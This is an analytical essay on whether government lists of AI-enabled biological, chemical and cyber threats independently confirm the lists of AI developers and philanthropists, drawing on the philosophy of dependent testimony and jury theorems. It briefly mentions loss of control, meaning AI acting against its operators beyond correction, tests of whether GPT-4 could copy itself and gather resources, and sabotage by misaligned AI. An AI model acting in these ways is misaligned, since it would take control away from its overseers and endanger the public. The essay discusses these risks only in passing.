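# Government security priorities and effective-altruist priorities on AI-enabled biological, chemical and cyber threats: how independent are they?

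## The shared list of threats and the dispute about it

Governments, AI developers and philanthropic funders all publish lists of the gravest dangers from advanced artificial intelligence, and biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks recur on them. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce instructed the government's AI testing centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work values, and sometimes pays for, tests of models' biological and cyber abilities. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards. It covers the same three threats and unauthorised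 access to technical systems, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

Agreement among such different bodies may help confirm their shared list, depending on how each body arrived at it. Some observers think the government largely adopted its list from the developers and philanthropists. Others think officials had their own reasons and information.

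### Terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Of these, the chemical and biological ones get most of the attention in the AI debate. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, had a single CBRN category. OpenAI has since narrowed that category to biological and chemical capabilities, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, still covers all four.

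Cyber misuse is the use of an AI system to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems without permission. An example is an extortionist using a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and then write a program to break in through it. The definition includes permission because the hospital's own technicians may run the same search as ordinary maintenance.

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools alone. Suppose three novices in ten can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and five in ten can when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is two in ten. A model that only repeats what is in the textbooks provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

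A scaling policy is a developer's published commitment to add safeguards when a model reaches stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company matched each level of capability to a set of protections and promised to pause development and deployment if the protections were not ready in time, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a developer that pauses alone may, in the company's view, leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

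The levels are capability thresholds, meaning levels of model ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to filters on dangerous content, controls on who may bypass the filters, and tighter security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without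 a person guiding each step.

### The two communities

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Part of it prioritizes preventing global catastrophes, because an event that kills a large share of humanity would outweigh most other harms even if it is unlikely. The main funder in this part of the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

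In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, two of the organisation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, date its AI work to 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. Berger and Oehlsen worry most about three things: extreme misuse, such as for bioweapons or authoritarian control; loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it; and military and technological change too fast for institutions to absorb. Their essay mentions cyber-attacks mainly as something to test models for. They favour the "if-then" structure of scaling policies. Their organisation also supports fellowships that prepare people for jobs in nonprofits, AI companies and government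 offices.

The central US government body is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when it was renamed after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Its mandate is almost the same as before, and it published nearly all of its work under the two earlier names.

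CAISI is small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

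CAISI works with older and much larger security agencies. Before CAISI took its current name in 2025, NIST set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The Energy Department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons. Since October 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also led a White House "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to recommend policy on matters including cybersecurity and biosecurity (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

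Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Peter Kyle, the minister who made the change, said the institute's work would stay the same. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

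### The sceptical argument

Suspicion about where governments get their view of AI risk became public in the winter of 2023–24. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on effective altruists in Washington policy circles, and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the funders linked to the movement "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat then interviewed people outside the movement. Several were uneasy about its influence, and some rejected the idea that officials had come under that influence. The sceptical case has four premises.

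1. The state's list of grave AI threats matches the list of the developers and philanthropies.
2. The developers and philanthropies had their list first.
3. Money, staff and tests carried that list into government.
4. A judgment formed in this way adds little to the judgment it came from.

Conclusion: government funding framed by security does not diversify judgment about AI risk.

The argument needs all four premises. Matching lists do not prove copying, because two groups can identify the same threats separately, just as two witnesses may both describe a red car because they both saw one. An earlier date does not prove it either, since one group can name a threat first without influencing the other. The sceptic therefore has to show how the list passed from one group to the other. Even then, people who learn of a threat from someone else can go on to check it for themselves. Premise 4 is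 that this did not happen, or was at least rare. It is a claim about evidence, while the other three are claims about history. It assumes that a judgment is independent only if it could have come out differently because it rests on its own evidence or reasoning.

Each of the historical premises needs qualifying. The lists overlap but are not identical. Anthropic's table of thresholds, for instance, has rows for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems and automated research, but no separate row for cyber misuse. The philanthropists' list includes loss of control, which the Commerce Department's mandate for CAISI does not mention. OpenAI points out that its December 2023 framework came well before any model had approached such capabilities, and CAISI's mandate came a year and a half after that framework. But governments had by then been guarding against chemical and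 biological weapons for decades, so premise 2 can be true only of a list of threats from AI. The money and fellowships in premise 3 would show at most that influence was possible, and it is harder to establish whether any of it was decisive.

The sceptic concludes only that the government's choice of threats should not raise anyone's confidence in the philanthropists' choice. AI-assisted bioweapons could still be as dangerous as officials fear, and government testing could still be worth its cost.

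### The reply

Mark Beall, former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, flatly rejected this kind of suspicion in comments to VentureBeat. He argued that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, had tracked its risks independently, and had not been duped. He pointed to the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI and its spending on AI safety. Beall has first-hand knowledge, but he also has an interest in the matter because his company, Gladstone AI, offers AI education and testing to government, though he says it has taken no philanthropic money. He was describing work on AI risk in general, so it remains unclear whether the Pentagon had arrived at these three threats, and on what evidence.

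A fuller reply needs two claims, and either could be true without the other.

Intelligence agencies collect threat intelligence, which is information about who intends to attack, with what means and against what targets. Scientists at weapons laboratories know which steps in making a weapon most people fail at, and secrecy laws keep such details from charities and from most employees of AI companies. Officials with access to this information could confirm a threat on the list, or remove it, for reasons that no outsider could supply. The NSA and the Energy Department are on the TRAINS taskforce, so they could contribute in this way. But CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so secret information has to reach its work through partner agencies. That information would seriously weaken the sceptic's argument if it helped officials choose the threats, but much less if it only helped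 them refine tests for threats already chosen.

Governments also have different aims from effective altruists. The Commerce Department told CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and foreign influence, to resist foreign regulation of American technology, and to secure US dominance in international standards. The British institute has a team on criminal misuse. Few of these aims have much to do with preventing a global catastrophe, and Berger and Oehlsen often find proposed rules against smaller-scale harms too restrictive. If groups with such different purposes both rank bioweapons near the top, it seems less likely that one copied the other. A sceptic could reply that these differences concern only the rest of the list, since a government might add backdoors and fraud for its own reasons and still have taken its concern about bioweapons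 from effective altruists.

### Why it matters whether the judgment is independent

In a field with one dominant funder, that funder's mistakes easily spread to everyone else. Berger and Oehlsen are alert to this, and write that they deliberately support people who disagree with them and with each other. They give the example of two papers on biological risk, both by researchers who had received the funder's money. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. In the other, researchers at the policy institute RAND found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two groups looked at somewhat different conditions, but they really did disagree about the size of a biological risk. A funder will find it much harder to pay for dissent about which risks deserve study,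 particularly those that nobody in its network has thought of.

Government money comes from taxpayers, and the people who spend it answer to voters and ministers, but it provides an independent check on effective-altruist priorities only if governments chose those threats on their own evidence. Consider a foundation officer who sees CAISI and UK AISI testing models for biological and cyber abilities. If the institutes reached their priorities independently, she has a second opinion in favour of her grants and may have a reason to move money to dangers that neither institute covers. But she would be counting one opinion twice if they took over the list that her foundation helped to spread, and the public money would add to the amount already spent on that opinion.

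The list is also becoming harder to revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but legislatures move more slowly. Because the developers' frameworks are, according to GovAI, a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, correcting an error in the list may now require a new statute.

The dispute also matters to people whose concerns are not on the list. VentureBeat describes critics who think that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of bias, misinformation and everyday cybersecurity. When the British government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers may have weighed these problems against bioweapons on their own evidence, in which case the critics lost an argument that they can try to reopen. But if ministers took the ranking from others,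 they may never have made the comparison.

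## When a second judgment adds evidence

Whether government testing gives the foundation officer a second opinion depends on what officials would have concluded if the dangers were less serious than she thinks. Philosophers and mathematicians have studied the same problem in juries, witnesses and disagreeing experts, and much of what they found also applies to institutions.

### What independence means

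Suppose a judge, who could be a person or an agency, is asked whether AI poses a grave threat of helping someone start an epidemic. The judge says yes 80% of the time when the threat is grave and 20% of the time when it is not. An observer starts with even odds and hears a yes. Because a yes is four times as likely when the threat is grave, the observer's odds become four to one, which is a probability of 80%.

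A second, equally accurate judge also says yes. If this judge worked separately from the first, the observer multiplies the odds by four again and gets sixteen to one, a probability of 94%.

The multiplication is right only if the two judgments are independent in the sense Barnett defines in *Belief Dependence*, which holds the truth of the claim fixed. Supposing the threat is grave, learning one judgment must neither raise nor lower the probability of the other, and the same must be true supposing the threat is not grave. The ordinary definition, that knowing one judgment doesn't help predict the other, would exclude any two good judges, because both tend to be right. With the accuracy assumed above, they would agree 68% of the time even if they had never met. Any connection that remains once the truth is held fixed must come from something else, such as a telephone call, a shared textbook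 or a shared employer.

Barnett defines dependence by what an informed observer would have expected in advance, so two people can be dependent in his sense without ever having had contact. He applies the definition to single opinions rather than to the people who hold them. If an agency copies one opinion but reaches a later one on its own, an observer who knows this should give the later opinion full weight.

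### Three routes to agreement

Two bodies may agree because one copied the other, because both relied on the same evidence, or because each had its own evidence, and the agreement alone does not show which. Following the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Alves and Posselt argue in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that people can hold exactly the same political opinion on completely different evidence, so being like-minded does not make them dependent.

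Copying can be harder to spot than one student looking at another's answer. Barnett imagines a student who asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. She may well be more reliable than any of the three, but her answer is useful only to someone who doesn't already know theirs. Similarly, if a ministry consults three AI companies and publishes the majority view, its judgment adds no evidence for anyone who already knows what the companies said.

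Bodies can share evidence without having any contact. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people can tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method they may each have discovered separately. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. A million verdicts that a particular chicken is male justify the same 90% confidence as one verdict, because when the method fails, it fails for everyone. Shared training can have a similar but weaker effect. Students whose teacher explained some topics well and others badly will tend to get the same questions wrong, even if none of them cheats.

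A second reading of the same evidence still has some value if readers can make mistakes. Alves and Posselt describe two experts who read the same new book and separately accept its main claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one, because either expert might have noticed a flaw that the other missed. The second expert protects the novice against careless reading, but much less against errors in the book's data that no reader could detect.

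People usually hope for separate evidence when they ask for a second opinion, as when two witnesses saw an event from different windows or two laboratories ran different experiments. In one special case, agreement is even stronger evidence than it would be between independent judges. Barnett describes two students with complementary skills, who are almost never weak on the same topic and so rarely agree on a wrong answer. If each is right five times in six, one answer justifies about 83% confidence and two independent answers that agree justify about 96%, but agreement between these two students justifies something between 96% and certainty. A company that understands AI models and an agency that understands weapons might be such a pair, if each would catch the mistakes the other tends to make.

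### The follower who adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known argument that a second opinion can add no evidence. In *Experts* (2001), he asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe something than the guru alone does.

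His proof uses the same arithmetic as the example above. Call the judges X and Y, and suppose that both say yes. The first yes multiplies the observer's odds by four. Y's yes then multiplies them by this ratio:

P(Y says yes, if X said yes and the threat is grave) ÷ P(Y says yes, if X said yes and the threat is not grave)

A pure copier always says yes after X has said yes, whether or not the threat is grave. So both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the observer's estimate stays at 80%.

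Someone who follows X only some of the time, whether 80% or 40%, also adds no evidence if they are equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Goldman described two ways Y's belief can add evidence to X's. Y might form the belief without relying on X, for example as a second eyewitness or through a separate experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X had never considered, and find that the objections fail.

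John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that an observer who knows little about how the judges reached their views may treat them as independent until she has some reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from some third expert or group of experts, and a layperson can know that this is common. He was more optimistic about scientists, because one might expect them to criticise each other. On Goldman's view, an observer needs some reason to believe that the officials in question think critically before she counts their agreement as extra support.

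Judgments can also fail to be independent because the people making them share an interest. Goldman warned that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its chances of funding, and its members will then confirm one another's mistakes. He cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference may be due to bias, or to companies mostly paying for trials of drugs that already look promising. The two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

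### Followers who can detect errors

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejected Goldman's principle as a general rule and argued that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He developed his reply in a later book, which Alexandra (2014) reviewed in *What to Believe Now*. The reply relies on what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who knows a subject. If most climate scientists accept the findings of a few colleagues on some point, their choice of whom to believe is still evidence, because people with their training are good at making that choice.

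A small calculation shows roughly how much such a choice can add. Suppose the observer thinks a source is equally likely to be a good judge, with the accuracy assumed earlier, or a useless one that says yes half the time regardless of the truth. A yes from this source raises her confidence from 50% to 65%. Then an agency that vets its sources repeats the yes. The agency always adopts the verdicts of good sources, but it also adopts those of useless sources half the time. Her confidence rises to 70%. More vetters would raise it further, but never above 80%, which is how confident she would be after a yes from a source she knew was good. A government that hires the best outside experts and accepts their conclusions can add only this kind of support.

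Lackey went further than Coady. According to Barnett, she argued in 2013 that philosophers have no good way to spell out the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. In her view, if the follower relies on the source critically, by checking the answer or the source's reliability, the follower's agreement does add some evidence. If the follower merely parrots the source, the opinion is worthless because it is irrational, not because it is dependent. Barnett accepts most of what she says about particular cases but thinks the chicken example refutes her general conclusion. The people who judge by the strut are all rational and reliable, and none of them parrots anyone, yet the second verdict adds nothing to the first.

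His treatment of checking, in which a student copies an answer and then goes over it with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake, is easy to apply to institutions. Suppose a checker like this reviews the judge who says yes 80% of the time when the threat is grave and 20% when it is not. The checker confirms every correct yes and lets through half of the incorrect ones, so the checker's agreement raises the odds that the threat is grave from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. But if the observer knows that the checker never changes an answer, agreement adds no evidence. An official review that has never altered a conclusion should therefore add little confidence, unless all the conclusions it reviewed were correct.

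The same disagreement recurs over rumours. Coady holds that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because each person who passes it on has judged it plausible. Alexandra objects that a group with shared false beliefs will find the wrong rumours plausible. He points to research on workplace rumours, which tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. In a workplace, people lose something by believing a false rumour, several of them have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. These conditions seem a reasonable guide to when a chain of officials will filter out errors. Officials who have come to share their advisers' assumptions are poorly placed to do so.

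### Agreement and departure in a partly dependent judge

Most real institutions fall somewhere between copying and working alone. Suppose the second judge has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judges separately, and the observer cannot tell which happened. If the first judge said yes and the threat is grave, the second says yes with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the threat is not grave, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A second yes is therefore 1.5 times as likely when the threat is grave, so it raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1 and the observer's confidence from 80% to 86%.

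Copying half the time therefore removes well over half the value of agreement. Even if three judges each toss a separate coin to decide whether to copy the first judge, and all three agree with the first, together they multiply the odds by less than one independent judge who agreed would.

A no from the half-copier is as strong as a no from a fully independent judge. The half-copier can contradict the first judge only by judging separately, so the observer knows it did not copy. The probability of a no after the first yes is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the threat is grave and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is not, so the odds fall by a factor of four, back to even.

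| How often the second judge copies | Confidence after a second yes | Confidence after a no | Chance of a no after a first yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 50% | 32% |
| A quarter of the time | 89% | 50% | 24% |
| Half the time | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Nine times in ten | 81% | 50% | 3% |
| Always | 80% | never happens | 0% |

A body that partly relies on a source is therefore more informative when it disagrees with that source than when it agrees. The more it copies, the less often it disagrees, but each disagreement remains just as informative. To find out whether a government judges AI threats independently, one can look for threats it added or dropped against the advice of its usual sources.

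A long record without disagreement can also be evidence of copying. Two independent judges with the accuracy assumed here would agree on ten separate questions in a row only about 2% of the time. But this figure depends heavily on how accurate the judges are. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on all ten more than a third of the time without any copying, so their agreement would be only weak evidence of it.

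Departing from someone else's judgment adds evidence only if the departure comes from a judgment about the truth. In Barnett's example, a student answering a logic question rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. When he disagrees with his neighbour, an observer learns that he rolled a six but learns nothing about the right answer. Similarly, a minister who removes a danger from an official list because voters find it uninteresting provides no evidence against the experts' view.

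### Many judges and the same misleading evidence

The theory of juries addresses these questions for more than two judges. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if jurors are each right more often than wrong, and independent in the sense defined above, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this result influential and controversial, and notes that other theorists have derived the opposite conclusion, that even enormous groups remain fallible.

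Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argued that common causes can make jurors' opinions dependent even if the jurors never speak to one another. Sunny weather may make all of them more lenient, for example, so that one juror's verdict helps to predict another's even when we already know whether the defendant is guilty. A more serious common cause is the evidence, since jurors usually all hear the same evidence. They therefore proposed a weaker form of independence, in which one juror's opinion doesn't help to predict another's once we know both the truth and every circumstance that affects more than one juror.

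Their theorem, which assumes only this weaker independence, is less encouraging than Condorcet's. They divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence points the right way and each juror is usually right, and hard ones, where it misleads and each juror is usually wrong to the same degree. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If seven problems in ten are easy, a very large jury will be right about 70% of the time. In their example, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative, and adding more doctors would not help.

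Theorists of juries have also measured dependence by the correlation between votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite three papers by Ladha, from 1992, 1993 and 1995, among the technical work on dependent opinions. Correlation leads to a convenient rule of thumb for how many independent judges a group is worth. Suppose that each of n judges makes a numerical estimate, and that an observer takes the average. If the errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent judges would achieve the same precision if their number were

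n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.67 independent judges (5 ÷ 3). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, five judges would equal 3.6 independent ones.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the observer gives each judge the same weight. It also assumes that the errors average to zero, so it does not account for all five judges always exaggerating by the same amount. ρ has to be the correlation between the judges' errors, which one can measure only from many past judgments that have since proved right or wrong. No such record exists for catastrophes that have never happened, so any value of ρ for governments and foundations is a guess.

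The number is also an average over all the answers the judges might give. The half-copier's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, so the formula gives 1.33 judges for the pair. That figure is the same whether or not they agree, but a yes from the half-copier moved the observer by six percentage points, and a no would have moved her by thirty.

### Five decisions

A government dealing with a dangerous technology names the threat, sets the threshold at which safeguards apply, builds the test, supplies evidence about attackers, and allocates money and authority. Independence is a property of individual judgments, so a government can copy one of these decisions from others and make another independently.

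Judgments about which threats are grave are the easiest to copy, because lists of them are short and public, and an official can adopt one quickly. The state has judged a danger independently if it would have left that danger off its list had its own information suggested the danger was not grave.

A threshold combines a fact (how much a model's help raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon) with a preference (how much extra risk is acceptable). Two agencies with identical evidence can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds. A state that copies a threshold word for word adopts its author's tolerance for risk along with the author's facts.

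Shared evidence is most misleading when institutions share a test, because their separate work can then look like confirmation. If five institutions put the same questions to the same model, they have run one test five times. Repeating the test would reveal a mistake in how someone ran it, but not a flaw in the questions. A state that got the idea of a threat from others could still design its own test, and the result would be new evidence about the model.

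Most other bodies cannot easily collect evidence about attackers. But this evidence usually bears on a different question from a test of a model, so an observer should not simply multiply the odds as she did for two judges of the same claim. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe two intelligence agents who each watch a different suspect. The suspects will hold a secret meeting only if both leave home at noon, so each agent sees half of what matters. Similarly, an attack needs both a model that can help and a person who wants its help. A company's finding that the model can help does not contradict an agency's finding that nobody is trying. If both findings point towards danger, together they support both conditions for an attack, while either alone supports only one.

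A government's money and authority are its own in a way that other parts of its position may not be, since only a government can pass a law or order its agencies to act. But this authority is not evidence about a threat, because making a threshold legally binding does not make it more accurate. Spending is slightly more informative, because officials who privately doubted a threat might be reluctant to give up other programmes to address it, though elections and lobbying also affect budgets.

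The order of these decisions also matters. Independent tests can show that a listed danger is smaller than people thought, and officials can then remove it. Tests can less easily reveal a missing danger, because nobody builds a test for a threat that nobody has named. A state that copied the list but did all later work independently could therefore correct the list's false alarms and still share all of its omissions.

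### Different priorities are not separate evidence

People who want government money to "diversify" judgment about AI may be hoping that more people will check the same facts, or that people with different aims will work on different dangers.

Two foundations that rely on the same research will fund different work if one cares most about deaths in the next ten years and the other about the survival of humanity. Together they will cover more dangers than either would alone, but neither has checked anything for the other, so if the research is wrong, both will be wrong. If two laboratories with the same aim run separate experiments, the conclusions they share will be better supported, but both will neglect dangers outside that aim.

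Jury theorems apply only to questions of fact. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct answer the "main metaphysical assumption" of these theorems. Whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure has such an answer. There may be no correct answer to whether a small chance of an epidemic matters more than a great deal of ordinary fraud, because that depends partly on one's values. If a government prioritizes fraud and a foundation prioritizes epidemics, their disagreement is not evidence that either has its facts wrong.

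Agreement about facts can still be stronger evidence when the two sides have different aims. According to Barnett, agreement is stronger evidence the more likely the two sides were to disagree beforehand. A ministry that wants its AI industry to grow quickly has a reason to doubt inconvenient findings about the industry's products, so its acceptance of such a finding is stronger evidence than an ally's would be. But a ministry that stands to gain powers or money from the same finding has no such reason to doubt it, however much its other aims differ.

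## Which list came first

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that the state's list of grave AI threats matches that of the developers and philanthropies. Premise 2 is that the developers and philanthropies had their list first. Nearly all the relevant documents are dated, so it is possible to check who wrote what and when. The answer depends on what counts as listing a threat. Officials may only name it, as when a minister mentions bioweapons in a speech. They may also say how capable a model has to be before someone must act, or describe the attack they expect, including who would carry it out and what the attacker could not do without AI.

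### Government concern before AI

The term CBRN comes from the military. During the Cold War, Western armed forces prepared for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, which they called NBC. Planners later added an R for radiological weapons, such as an ordinary bomb packed with radioactive material, which a terrorist could build far more easily than a nuclear bomb. Governments were concerned about these kinds of weapons before the term existed. Britain opened a chemical warfare site at Porton Down in 1916, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

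On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo underground trains, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. The sect had plenty of money and several trained scientists. It had also tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts killed nobody. The next year the US Congress passed a law to train and equip local emergency services for chemical and biological attacks.

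In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' origin. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys vaccines and treatments against threats such as anthrax.

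In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commissioners thought terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No terrorist attack with either kind of weapon caused mass casualties in those five years, so official judgments about these threats can also be too alarming. The commissioners said the country should worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists becoming biologists, because the skills were so hard to acquire. A second panel, led by the former senator Joe Lieberman and the first homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, issued a national plan for biodefence in October 2015. That panel was private and Open Philanthropy has helped to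 fund it, so its views are weaker evidence of what the government thought independently.

Officials had also long worried about computer intrusion. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and in 1997 a presidential commission warned that attackers could use computers to disrupt power supplies, banking and other essential services.

Open Philanthropy came to biosecurity much later. Staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, had begun to look at the subject by 2014, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority in 2015. It reasoned that a pandemic, natural or deliberate, could be among the worst global catastrophes, that advances in biotechnology might raise the danger, and that few other foundations were working on it. The US government was already spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence, so Open Philanthropy looked for useful work that this money didn't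 cover. Its first programme officer for biosecurity, Jaime Yassif, had worked on biological threats at the Department of Defense. On biological weapons in general, then, knowledge passed from the government to the philanthropists, the opposite of what the sceptic describes.

### Early warnings about AI

Premise 2 concerns threats from AI, and the earliest official work on those threats was on cyber. In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Without human help, seven computer systems searched software for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. The organisers mainly wanted better defences, but building such a system also required automating attacks.

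Researchers connected to effective altruism described the risk more broadly in February 2018, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage and colleagues. Contributors came from OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risk, and other organisations. The paper discussed automated hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, but bioweapons were not a main topic. The movement's own writing at the time usually treated AI and engineered pandemics as separate dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic.

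In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, warned in its final report that AI could speed up cyberattacks and help an adversary design a more lethal pathogen. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The technology industry therefore had a say in this judgment, but the commissioners could not have copied it from an AI company's scaling policy, because no company had one yet.

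The most widely cited early experiment began with an invitation from a government laboratory. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The talk was for the laboratory's regular conference on scientific advances that could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The company's scientists had not considered the question before, and they ran a test to prepare. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) reported that in under six hours their software proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. One of the paper's four authors worked at Spiez.

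The results were only predictions. Nobody made any of the compounds, and a would-be poisoner would still have had to do so. The software was also a specialist tool, very different from a chatbot. But the paper's history matters for premise 2, because a company produced evidence of the danger only after officials responsible for protecting a treaty asked about it.

### The lists of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how they were tested. The card's twelve headings included weapons and cybersecurity, along with false statements, biased treatment of different groups, privacy and economic effects. More than fifty outside experts had examined the model. Those who studied weapons found that GPT-4 could shorten a researcher's search for information but that access to it was not enough to make a weapon. In cybersecurity, it could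 draft deceptive emails and explain some software flaws, but its mistakes limited its use in a real attack. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively.

So OpenAI had named biological, chemical and cyber threats from a general-purpose model before the White House published a list for such models. But it had not yet given them priority over the other dangers on the card or set a threshold at which a future model would need stronger safeguards.

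On 21 July 2023 the White House published voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems for several dangers, including biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to developing or using a weapon; help with finding and exploiting software flaws; a model's capacity to copy itself; its control of physical equipment; and bias and discrimination. Without knowing who proposed each item, it is hard to say whether the list reflects the government's judgment or the companies'. Officials published it after months of meetings with the companies, and one signatory had already covered most of the same risks in March.

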